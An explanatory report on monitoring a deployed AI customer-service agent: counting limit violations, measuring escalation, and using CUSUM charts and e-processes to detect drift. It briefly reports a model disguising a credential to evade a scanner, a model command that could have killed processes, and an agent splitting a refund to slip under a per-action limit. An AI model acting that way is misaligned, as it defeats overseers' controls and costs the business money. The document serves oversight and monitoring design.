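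People's attention also fades as they review more items. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Approving prompts during a task also differs from checking transcripts for violations. Still, the retailer should keep reading batches short, and it could add a few known violations to each batch to measure how many its readers miss.

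AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends much the same combination, with automated scoring of sampled live sessions and periodic human review. It also advises recording every change to the agent alongside the scores, so that a team can trace a shift in the scores to its cause. The advice is sensible, but AWS sells a scoring service and gives no error rates for it.

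### What to count

The table shows an invented week for the retailer. The agent asked the payment software 21 times for a refund above the limit. The software blocked 19 of these requests. It let the other two through because it ignored the cost of delivery.

| Measure | In 7,000 sessions | Per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations attempted and blocked | 19 | 2.7 |
| Violations completed | 2 | 0.3 |
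| Sessions with at least one violation | 12 | 1.7 |
| Requests to staff for permission to exceed the limit | 35 | 5.0 |

Qi and colleagues recommend counting both individual violations and the sessions that contain them. Twenty-one violations in 12 sessions mean that the agent often tried more than once in the same session, which a count of sessions alone would not show.

The retailer needs to track rates rather than counts because its volume of traffic changes. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's had driven much further. Per 1,000 miles, Zoox's cars left autonomous mode about seven times as often.

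A plain count also gives every violation the same weight, however serious it is. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. Suppose 18 of the blocked requests exceeded the limit by $10 each and one exceeded it by $2,000. The attempted overpayments total $2,180, or about $311 per 1,000 sessions, and the $2,000 request accounts for 92% of that. In the two completed violations, the agent overpaid by $7 each time, which works out to $2 per 1,000 sessions. Because one extreme case can dominate the weighted figure, the retailer should also report the week's worst case.

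For violations with no obvious monetary cost, Anthropic graded sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. On the harm scale, 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. The other scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. With both scores, the retailer can distinguish an agent that cancels an order unprompted from one that cancels it because the customer insisted.

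### Blocked attempts, permission requests and zero counts

A blocked attempt is evidence of what the agent would do without the block. If an update to the payment software switched off the limit for a week, the retailer could expect to lose about $2,200 instead of $14. Blocked attempts are also more frequent than completed ones, so a change in the agent shows up in them sooner. Qi and colleagues list refused permissions among the early signs of trouble.

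The agent's response to a block matters as much as the blocked attempt. It may explain the limit to the customer, ask staff for help or look for another way to pay the customer. When OpenAI was internally using a model built for long tasks, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The retailer could similarly pass a session to staff after the second blocked refund.

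An agent may try to exceed a limit because it misread a price or because its prompt gives an outdated limit, not only because it is ignoring its limits. If the prompt is outdated, correcting it should reduce the number of attempts within days.

The retailer should count requests for wider permission separately, because an agent that asks before refunding $140 is keeping to its limit. If requests increase, the limit may no longer suit the work, for example because prices have risen. The retailer should also record how often staff approve the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. If staff approve nearly every $140 refund, the agent's effective limit is at least $140, even though the written limit is lower.

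A count of zero can mean that the agent obeyed the rule, that the situation never arose, or that the check is broken. The retailer should therefore also count how many customers ask for more than $100, because the agent has no occasion to break the limit in a week when nobody does. If 50 customers asked for more than $100 and the agent never tried to pay it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on how often it would. Reporting "no violations in 7,000 sessions" would make this evidence look much stronger than it is. To rule out a broken check, the retailer can regularly request an over-limit refund through a test account and confirm that the software blocks and records it.

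### A limit split across permitted actions

Suppose a customer wants $270 back for a coffee machine, and the agent issues three refunds of $90. Each is below the $100 limit, so all three pass a check on single actions. No violations are recorded, although the agent has paid out almost three times what the retailer intended.

A check on the whole session adds up the refunds and blocks the second one, which would bring the total to $180. If the customer comes back in two more sessions, the retailer has to add up refunds by order or by customer over several weeks. A total that covers more refunds also flags more legitimate cases. A customer who received three damaged parcels may well be owed $90 for each, and somebody has to review that case before the agent can pay.

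Code can only add up what its programmers thought to include, so it may miss an agent that combines a $90 refund with $90 of store credit and a free replacement. An AI judge that reads the whole session can assess what the actions achieve together, even if nobody wrote a rule for that combination. Pan and colleagues propose using both, with fixed rules for clearly prohibited actions and a monitor for sequences whose steps look ordinary but together don't fit the authorised task.

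The whole-session check has to run before any money is paid out. If a judge reads the session half an hour later, the retailer learns about the $270 but may not get it back, and at 1,000 sessions a day the agent will have started about 20 more sessions by then.

### How developers monitor their own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long series of acceptable steps by a model could produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

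To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It doesn't give the number of cases, the share caught or the rate of false alarms. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The severity ratings are open to question, because one of the low-severity misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was permitted to end on one machine if it had not timed out. Like a blocked refund, that attempt should be rated by what it could have done.

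*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor at Google DeepMind that has reviewed a million tasks by the company's internal programming agents and passed suspicious cases to people. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness to achieve the user's goal, with no hostile intent. Low-risk and reversible actions can be reviewed later, but the most dangerous ones call for a monitor that blocks them before they happen.

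Shah and Flynn name three measures for such a system: coverage (the share of activity monitored), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour caught) and time to response. They give no values for them. Coverage and recall need to be read together, because a monitor that covers 90% of sessions and catches 83% of the violations in them catches about 75% overall, if violations are equally common in the sessions it doesn't cover. Recall is the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed, so a company has to estimate it from planted cases or careful human reading. Anthropic's error rates have limitations, but they are more informative than anything in the other two accounts.

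### The range in which the limits hold

Test and monitoring results apply only to the conditions in which the retailer obtained them. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend releasing an agent only within a validated operating range and widening its use in steps. The agent must first pass a replay of all known failures, then simulated stress tests, and finally a trial in which it either handles limited live traffic or runs without its actions taking effect. If a violation occurs in the trial, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

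They mention a rule of thumb for the stress tests: a rate of catastrophic events below 0.1% and practically no violations of hard rules. They don't explain how they derived the 0.1%, and supporting it would again take about 3,000 tests without a catastrophic event. Between assessments, the retailer can track the share of sessions that fall outside the tested range, for example because customers write in a language that no test covered. If that share rises, the earlier results become weaker evidence, even if violations stay at zero.

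There is little field evidence on how well any of this works. Pan and colleagues describe limiting agents' actions as sound engineering practice, but say nobody has yet quantified how it affects reliability in the field.

The limits themselves can also change gradually. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analysed a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents, so its findings don't describe any one company. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but rarely named who writes the rules that these controls enforce. They named somebody with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it. Reviewers looked at each change separately, so nobody was responsible for noticing the combined effect of many small changes.

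Permissions can accumulate quickly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The retailer's staff might raise the refund limit to $120 before Christmas, exempt delivery costs in January and exempt regular customers in February. Each change would reduce the number of recorded violations even if the agent behaved the same way. The retailer can keep the figures comparable by also counting refunds against the limits in force at the last full assessment.

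## How is escalation behaviour measured between full assessments?

The payment software records refund requests above $100, but a disputed charge that the agent settles alone looks like any other closed session. The retailer therefore has to measure escalation by comparing what the agent did with what it should have done. The agent escalates well if it passes on the cases that need a person and handles the rest itself. It must pass them on early enough for the person to change the outcome, include enough information for a decision, and take no further action on the disputed matter until the person has decided.

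### Why the escalation rate is a poor measure

Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 daily sessions need a person: 20 disputed charges and 30 other cases, such as refunds above the limit. The agent escalates 60 sessions a day, and 40 of those need a person. Three months later, it still escalates 60 a day, but only 30 of those need a person.

| Measure | At first | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
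| Sessions escalated | 60 | 60 |
| Justified escalations | 40 | 30 |
| Needless escalations | 20 | 30 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 |
| Share of necessary cases caught (recall) | 80% | 60% |
| Share of escalations that were justified (precision) | 67% | 50% |

The escalation rate is 6% on both dates, although the number of missed cases has doubled. If each escalation costs $5 in staff time and each missed case costs $100, the retailer still spends $300 a day on escalations, but its daily losses from missed cases rise from $1,000 to $2,000. The raw rate tracks only the smaller cost, so it can't measure escalation behaviour on its own.

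A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, lists missing tools, incomplete knowledge and unclear policies among possible reasons an agent too often declines to act. A fall in the rate is equally worth investigating, even though it saves staff time.

Precision is easy to measure because staff already handle all 60 escalated cases and can record whether each one needed them. Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are among the 940 sessions that staff did not see.

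### Finding the cases that the agent kept

People have to read some of those 940 sessions. In the first period, a random sample of 100 contains about one missed case on average, and about a third of such samples contain none. Even after the misses double, a sample has a 35% chance of containing at most one, so the retailer could easily overlook the change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends including groups of unflagged cases where the monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose a filter selects the 90 of the 940 sessions in which the customer mentions a bank or an unfamiliar payment. These 90 contain eight of the ten missed cases, and the other 850 contain two. If people read 50 sessions from each group, they find between four and five missed cases on average.

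As with the sessions that the two-stage judge cleared, they have to weight the two groups separately. Each risky session they read represents 90/50 = 1.8 sessions, and each of the others represents 850/50 = 17. The estimated number of missed cases is therefore

1.8 × (misses found in the risky group) + 17 × (misses found in the rest).

If the readers find four misses in the risky group and none in the rest, the weighted estimate is about seven misses. Without the weights, scaling four misses in 100 sessions up to 940 sessions would give about 38, nearly four times the true number.

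The standard error, a measure of how far estimates typically fall from the truth, is about six missed cases with this method and about nine with a random sample of the same size. Most of the remaining error comes from the larger group, where each miss found adds 17 to the estimate. Pooling seven days of samples reduces the standard error of the daily average to about two, which is low enough to notice a rise from 10 to 20 missed cases a day, but people then have to read 700 sessions a week. Skipping the larger group would save time, but reviewers would then miss the disputes that the filter doesn't recognise.

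A better filter would put more of the missed cases in the risky group. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into narrow questions for small AI models and ordinary code that combines their answers. For the retailer, one question could be whether the customer disputed a charge, and another whether the agent passed the case on. The code would flag every session where the answer was yes to the first and no to the second. Because the questions are separate, the reader can also see which answers led to the flag.

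Mazza and Levi tested their method on four tasks, one of which concerns escalation and consists of 371 dialogues in which the evidence is spread over several turns. Averaged across the four tasks, their method was the most accurate of those compared. Its verdicts also stayed nearly the same across repeated runs, whereas a substantial share of the reasoning models' verdicts changed. Mazza and Levi work for the company Plurai and tested their own method, so the retailer would still need to compare the filter's verdicts with those of its own readers.

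### How well agents judge when to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured recall and precision for agents that lacked information they needed. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. In one task, for example, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told what "quick" means. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question concerns one of the missing facts.

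Recall is the share of missing facts that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned one. The researchers combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that uncovers four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. The retailer's agent would score 73% at first and 55% three months later. The score gives recall and precision equal weight, but the retailer loses $100 on a missed case and only $5 on a needless escalation. The retailer should therefore report recall and precision alongside the score.

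On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14%, although their precision was almost the same, at 54% and 55%. On the programming tasks, none of the four models asked about more than 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. Its recall also varied widely between database and programming tasks, so the retailer could learn little about disputed charges from a good result on refunds.

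The missing facts often became apparent only during the work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The retailer's tests should therefore include customers who first ask about a parcel and mention an unfamiliar charge several messages later. In *OR-License* (2026), which tested eleven models on industrial planning problems, agents likewise kept seeking information while developing and checking their solutions. For some models, questions at these later stages were associated with a higher share of resolved issues.

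Agents may perform better or worse in customer service than these results suggest. Every task in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark lacked some information, so it doesn't measure how often an agent asks when nothing is missing, as in 950 of the retailer's 1,000 sessions. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard later added Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 27.7% of the tasks when it had to decide whether to ask, compared with 24.3% for Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error.

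An agent can also recognise that it is uncertain and still decide not to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the level of confidence at which it should. If the agent is right with probability p and an error costs W, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Escalating costs L in staff time. The agent should escalate when acting costs more, which is when

p < 1 − L/W.

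With the retailer's costs of $5 and $100, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 95% sure. This threshold applies only where the retailer lets the agent choose whether to escalate. A disputed charge, for example, must go to a person however confident the agent is.

In one study, eight models predicted outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, then decided whether to act on the prediction or escalate. They were told how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each situation. GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when the rule was 91% accurate, whereas GPT-5-mini did not escalate that often until the rule's accuracy fell to about 53%. In a separate comparison, where the models were not told the rule's accuracy, they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation.

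Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation can help. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a ratio of four to one and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions about escalating rose from 65% to 87%. These were single yes-or-no predictions without customers or tools, so the models' thresholds for escalating will not carry over to the retailer's agent. But the thresholds differed widely even within one model family, which is a good reason to measure escalation again after changing the underlying model.

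### What stops and interruptions reveal in use

Companies can easily count how often a deployed agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic compared this with how often users interrupted the agent in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more often as tasks became more complex, with more than twice the rate on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

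This pattern suggests that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The comparison doesn't identify which sessions needed a question, so it can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. In 35% of its stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. 32% of user interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent probably should have asked first. Claude itself classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

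The retailer's closest equivalents are customers who demand a person and staff who step in unasked. Readers should check these sessions for missed escalations, but an increase doesn't prove the agent has become worse. Claude Code's users, for example, interrupted it more often as they gained experience, but they had also begun to approve fewer actions in advance and may have been attempting harder tasks.

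A low interruption rate is similarly ambiguous. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once when an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions. This is convenient for users, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other chats should also have been interrupted.

### Whether a person takes over early enough

The best field evidence on timing comes from an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent on standardised requests while they handled other chats themselves. The rest handled all chats without the agent.

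The agent shortened chats on average, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chats it could handle. A human supervisor took over when monitoring software escalated a chat or when the supervisor decided to step in. When the software escalated a problem beyond the agent's ability, the supervisor largely preserved the quality of service. When it escalated because the customer was already frustrated, the supervisor was less successful, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find information or offer solutions. Supervisors who took over on their own judgment, before the customer became frustrated, limited the decline.

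Alibaba randomised the workers but not the timing of takeovers, so frustrated customers may also have had harder problems. Only 17% of chats received a rating. The agent dates from 2024 and did not choose when to escalate. Still, the results are a reason to measure when a person takes over as well as whether one does.

The retailer can count the customer's messages between the first mention of a disputed charge and the escalation. If the median rises from one to four, escalation has worsened even if recall is unchanged. The retailer can also record how often the customer had to ask for a person. According to *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), the system should start the handover before a frustrated user has to ask repeatedly, and should tell the user why.

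### Messages that staff can act on

Jarmak requires every escalation message from the programming agents she runs to name the outcome at stake, ask a question that a person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system cannot decide. For the retailer, a message might explain that a customer disputes a $64 charge for an order she says she cancelled, and that the log contains her request but no confirmation. It would ask whether to refund the charge or reject the dispute, recommend a refund, and state that a person must decide disputed charges.

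The person handling an escalation also needs the evidence. *Agentic Metacognition* recommends a readable summary of the conversation, the user's details and everything the agent has tried, so that the customer doesn't have to repeat anything. The retailer can put the question first and link to the full record. It can check whether this works by measuring how often staff have to ask the customer for information already in the conversation.

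Jarmak judges success by whether engineers avoid learning to ignore the messages. Her agents should not wake her for routine matters, but she has not measured whether this arrangement saves attention or catches more errors. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many actions are monitored. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. In the retailer's second period, half of all escalations are needless, so staff may begin to close them without reading carefully.

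A recommendation may make this worse, since the quickest response is to accept it. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 participants in which requiring deliberate thought reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers, although participants disliked the most effective methods. The retailer could hide the recommendation in a random share of cases until staff have decided. If staff agree with the agent much more often when they can see its recommendation, they are probably relying on it. Planting a few cases with a wrong recommendation would show how often staff accept an error.

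### What the agent may do while it waits

An approval step can't prevent a mistake if the agent acts before the answer arrives. Suppose the agent escalates the $64 dispute, then gives the customer $64 in store credit to keep her happy. If a member of staff rejects the claim an hour later, the customer may already have spent the credit. The escalation still counts towards recall because it was correct, even though it didn't prevent the payment.

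Jarmak advises specifying what pauses during an escalation, which later actions the system forbids, what ends the pause, and how the system rejects an outdated approval. If too much pauses, one unclear case can hold up unrelated work. The retailer's agent could keep answering the customer's question about a parcel while the payment software blocks refunds, credit and replacements for the disputed order.

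An approval goes out of date when the case changes. Suppose a member of staff reads the case at 10:00, the customer's bank returns the $64 at 10:30, and the member of staff approves a refund at 11:00. The customer gets her money twice. The payment software should tie each approval to a particular amount and state of the order, and require a new approval if either has changed.

The retailer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes an agent that asks which of two orders to cancel and follows a default if no answer arrives within a set time. For a disputed charge, the default should move no money and pass the case to another member of staff. A default that grants the refund would let the agent settle the dispute alone whenever staff are too busy to answer.

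The log can provide three weekly counts: actions on a disputed matter before a decision, approvals recorded after the action they were meant to authorise, and cases that passed their time limit without an answer. The first two should be zero, but a zero is convincing only if the block works. Jarmak audited an approval queue she had built for her own agents and found that some scripts bypassed it when a required component was missing. She recommends testing the process with a real rejection. The retailer can dispute a charge on a test account, have a member of staff reject the refund, and check that no money or credit reaches the account.

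## When should monitoring bring a full assessment forward?

Suppose violations normally occur in 0.2% of the retailer's sessions, or about two a day. If the rate triples to 0.6%, the retailer wants to know long before the next planned assessment. But two is an average, and some days will have five or six violations even though the agent hasn't changed. The retailer needs a rule to distinguish such days from a real increase.

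### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level raises an alarm if a count at least as high as the day's would occur only about 5% of the time by chance. With an average of two violations a day, the alarm goes off at five. This is a reasonable rule for a single check, but if the retailer repeats it every day, an unchanged agent will set off a false alarm about every 19 days, and 80% of months will contain at least one.

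Testing more often produces more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of retesting a rolling average after every new observation. In simulated streams of 1,200 items where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. Testing more measures also adds false alarms. If the retailer tests ten unrelated measures a day at the 5% level, there will be at least one false alarm on about 40% of days.

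A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 30 daily tests, the retailer would wait for a day with at least eight violations. False alarms would nearly disappear, but detection would take about four days on average, because even at the tripled rate only about a quarter of days reach eight violations. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) found the same trade-off in five widely used drift detectors. The correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes.

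### A cumulative-sum chart for the retailer's agent

Each daily test uses only that day's data. If the alarm is set at five violations a day, four violations on each of five consecutive days would never trigger it, although together they are strong evidence of an increase. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence across days by adding up a score for every session.

The score measures how much better the session fits the higher rate than the normal one. A session with a violation is three times as probable at 0.6% as at 0.2%, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10. A clean session is very slightly less probable at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.994/0.998), or about −0.004. After each session the new sum is

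S = max(0, previous S + score).

The retailer raises the alarm when S reaches 5. S never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later increase in violations. About 274 clean sessions cancel one violation, so S tends to rise when violations come closer together than that.

The table follows one invented run in which the rate triples after the second violation.

| Clean sessions since the last violation | Sum before the new violation | Sum after it |
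|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| 90 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
| 210 | 1.49 | 2.59 |
| 60 | 2.35 | 3.44 |
| 320 | 2.16 | 3.26 |
| 180 | 2.54 | 3.63 |
| 250 | 2.63 | 3.73 |
| 130 | 3.21 | 4.31 |
| 90 | 3.94 | 5.04 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at the ninth violation after the change, about 1,500 sessions or a day and a half later. No single gap between violations in the table is unusual, since even an unchanged agent sometimes has two violations within 60 sessions.

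The average delay follows from the average score. At the higher rate, a session adds 0.006 × 1.10 − 0.994 × 0.004, or about 0.0026. Dividing 5 by 0.0026 gives about 1,900 sessions. The floor at zero shortens the delay, and an approximation that allows for it is

(5 + e⁻⁵ − 1)/0.0026 ≈ 1,540 sessions.

The alarm therefore comes after one and a half to two days. At the normal rate, a session subtracts about 0.0018 on average, and the time between false alarms is approximately

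(e⁵ − 5 − 1)/0.0018 ≈ 79,000 sessions,

or 79 days. Both approximations ignore the fact that the last violation usually carries the sum somewhat past 5. A more exact calculation gives a delay of 1.7 days and a false alarm every 113 days.

Even if a monthly assessment always detected the higher rate, it would take 15 days on average. By then the agent would have committed about 60 more violations than normal, compared with about seven by the time of the CUSUM alarm. A real monthly assessment would also miss some increases. At the tripled rate, 300 randomly chosen sessions have a 16% chance of containing no violations.

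The chart's advantage over a well-chosen daily limit is smaller. An alarm set at six violations a day would catch the tripled rate in about 1.8 days, almost as quickly as the chart, but would raise a false alarm about every 61 days. A retailer without a statistician could start with that limit and do almost as well.

### Choosing the threshold and the normal rate

According to the formulas in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it. Raising the retailer's threshold from 5 to 6 almost triples the time between false alarms and adds about 0.4 days to the delay.

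Hospitals can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) shows how to choose a limit for deaths after surgery so that the chance of a false alarm over one year is 5%. The same standard would require a threshold of about 9 for the retailer, and the alarm would then take a little over three days. The longer wait is worthwhile if investigations are expensive and two more days of violations would do little harm.

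With noisier data, a strict threshold can delay detection much more. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor for unequal treatment of insurance groups by clinical risk models. In a trial of only six runs, doubling the threshold lengthened the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 measurement windows. At every threshold, the monitor missed the change in two of the six runs. The average delay excludes those misses, so it makes the monitor look faster than it is.

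A wrong estimate of the normal rate does more damage than a slightly wrong threshold. If the agent's true normal rate is 0.3% instead of 0.2%, the retailer's chart raises a false alarm about every two weeks. If the agent was already misbehaving when the retailer measured the normal rate, the misbehaviour will count as normal. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in long dialogues, where the models' performance declined from the first turn, before any reference period. In another experiment, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 changes in a second model and 1 of 18 in a third. The retailer should therefore re-estimate the normal rate for each new model, using sessions that people have checked.

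Improving the measurement may help more than refining the statistics applied to it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways to detect when a model starts inventing content. Adding up scores over time shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens (short pieces of text), while a better method of scoring each token shortened it by 12.9.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Another kind of sequential test, based on an *e-process*, limits the chance of ever raising one. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes such tests as valid at all stopping times, so a company can check the result at any time and stop for any reason.

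One way to understand an e-process is as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1. Each violation multiplies the money by 3, and each clean session multiplies it by 0.994/0.998. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average multiplier is

0.002 × 3 + 0.998 × (0.994/0.998) = 1,

so the bets are fair and the retailer should expect neither gain nor loss. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches $20 to one in 20. If it does reach $20, either something unlikely has happened or the rate has changed.

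These multipliers are the CUSUM scores before taking logarithms. Unlike the CUSUM total, the money has no floor. After 30 normal days it will have shrunk so much that, if the rate then tripled, it would take about three weeks to get back to $1. The retailer could avoid this by starting a new test every week, but each new test would bring another 5% chance of a false alarm. The CUSUM chart is therefore better suited to indefinite monitoring, and the e-process to a limited period, such as the first two weeks after a change of model.

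Li used e-processes to tell a change in an AI judge from a change in the product it grades. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores some items from a fixed set that people have already scored. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores means the judge has changed.

On streams without change, the e-process for the judge raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs, far fewer than the repeated ordinary test. When Li replaced the judge with another version from the same model family, a method with 200 human-scored items detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 items, scored again a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A carefully calibrated method related to the CUSUM chart kept false alarms low but detected this subtle change in only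 8% and 40% of runs on the two datasets.

Too few human-scored items can also lead a company to repair the wrong thing. With the smaller set, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in most runs where the judge had become much stricter. Li also found that a test on pooled scores never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, whereas separate tests for each topic could. The retailer might therefore test refunds, deliveries and disputed charges separately, with a stricter threshold for each to limit the total number of false alarms.

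These results come from existing collections of AI answers and summaries, and Li introduced the changes, so the results do not show how often a deployed agent's judge changes. They suggest that a retailer would need perhaps 200 old conversations about disputed charges, with agreed human verdicts, for the judge to keep grading alongside the new ones.

### Triggers that need no statistics

Even the most serious violation adds only 1.10 to the CUSUM, so it takes at least five violations to reach the threshold. A single severe violation, such as the agent paying out $2,000 by mistake, should therefore be enough for the retailer to bring the full assessment forward.

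A change to the agent can also bring a full assessment forward, before any violation has occurred. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow. Some of these changes come from outside. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists three things to watch: the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, the versions and data formats of its tools, and its surroundings or workload. If the company behind the order database renames a field, the agent may start reading the wrong amount, although nobody at the retailer has changed the agent.

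Lost logs are easy to overlook because they make the figures look better. Suppose the system stops logging refused refunds for three days, and the software counts the 3,000 sessions from those days as clean. That subtracts about 12 from the CUSUM, enough to return it to zero from any value below the threshold. The retailer should treat those sessions as missing, pause the chart and find out what the agent did while the logging was down.

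The table gives possible rules for the invented agent. They are a matter of judgment, and another company might reasonably choose others.

| Trigger | First response | When to hold a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alarm | Read the sessions behind it that day | If the increase is real and has no simple cause |
| One severe violation | Suspend the agent's refunds | Before restoring them |
| New underlying model | Start with a small share of sessions | Before giving it all of them |
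| New tool or wider permissions | Read a larger sample of the sessions that use them | Soon afterwards, for the parts affected |
| New group of users | Sample their sessions separately | If results differ from those for earlier users |
| Lost logs | Have staff approve refunds until logging works | If other records cannot fill the gap |

### From a closer look to suspension

Going straight from an alarm to a full assessment would waste money. Suppose a real fault triples the violation rate once every 20 weeks, and false alarms come every 113 days, or about 16 weeks. Slightly more than half of all alarms are then false. If every alarm led to a $2,000 assessment, the retailer would spend about $220 a week on these assessments.

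The easiest first step is to read the sessions that caused the alarm. A typical alarm involves about nine violations, and one person can read those sessions in an hour or two. If all nine customers asked for delivery costs back, the prompt's explanation of the rule is probably poor, and the retailer can correct it and run a quick test. If the nine have nothing in common, the retailer should read a larger sample, including sessions without recorded violations.

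While people investigate, the retailer can narrow the agent's permissions. Lowering the refund limit from $100 to $50 reduces what a fault can cost, and most customers will still get an answer. However, staff must handle the larger refunds as long as the lower limit is in place. Suspending the agent is justified when violations are severe, nobody understands the cause, or narrower permissions would not stop the harm. Somebody needs the authority to suspend it at short notice.

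After an alarm, the retailer resets the CUSUM to zero and continues monitoring. If the reading found no fault but another alarm comes within a week, that finding was probably wrong, because an unchanged agent would trigger a second alarm that soon only about 6% of the time. A full assessment is then justified. The retailer should also restore permissions only if a full assessment supports it, since violations will naturally be rarer while the agent is allowed to do less.

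### Guidelines on frequency, speed and recalibration

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes that companies monitor riskier deployed AI systems more often and in more detail, and update their monitoring requirements when the model, the setting or the known risks change. It also proposes that companies set targets for the average time to detection and decide in advance what happens if they miss them, for example an external audit.

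The guidelines give no target for detection time in hours or days. The retailer could derive one from its costs, but an average detection time can mislead. If it detects nine faults within a day and the tenth after 100 days, the average is about 11 days, which isn't close to any of the ten. The average also leaves out faults that nobody detects. A target such as "no completed overpayment undetected for more than a day" would be more useful, and the retailer can check it with planted test cases.

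Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds and baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes. Recalibrating keeps a chart accurate when customers' behaviour changes, but it can hide a slow decline. If violations rise from 0.2% to 0.25% in one quarter and to 0.3% in the next, and the retailer adopts each new rate as its baseline, the chart may never raise an alarm. The retailer should also compare each new baseline with the one from the last full assessment.

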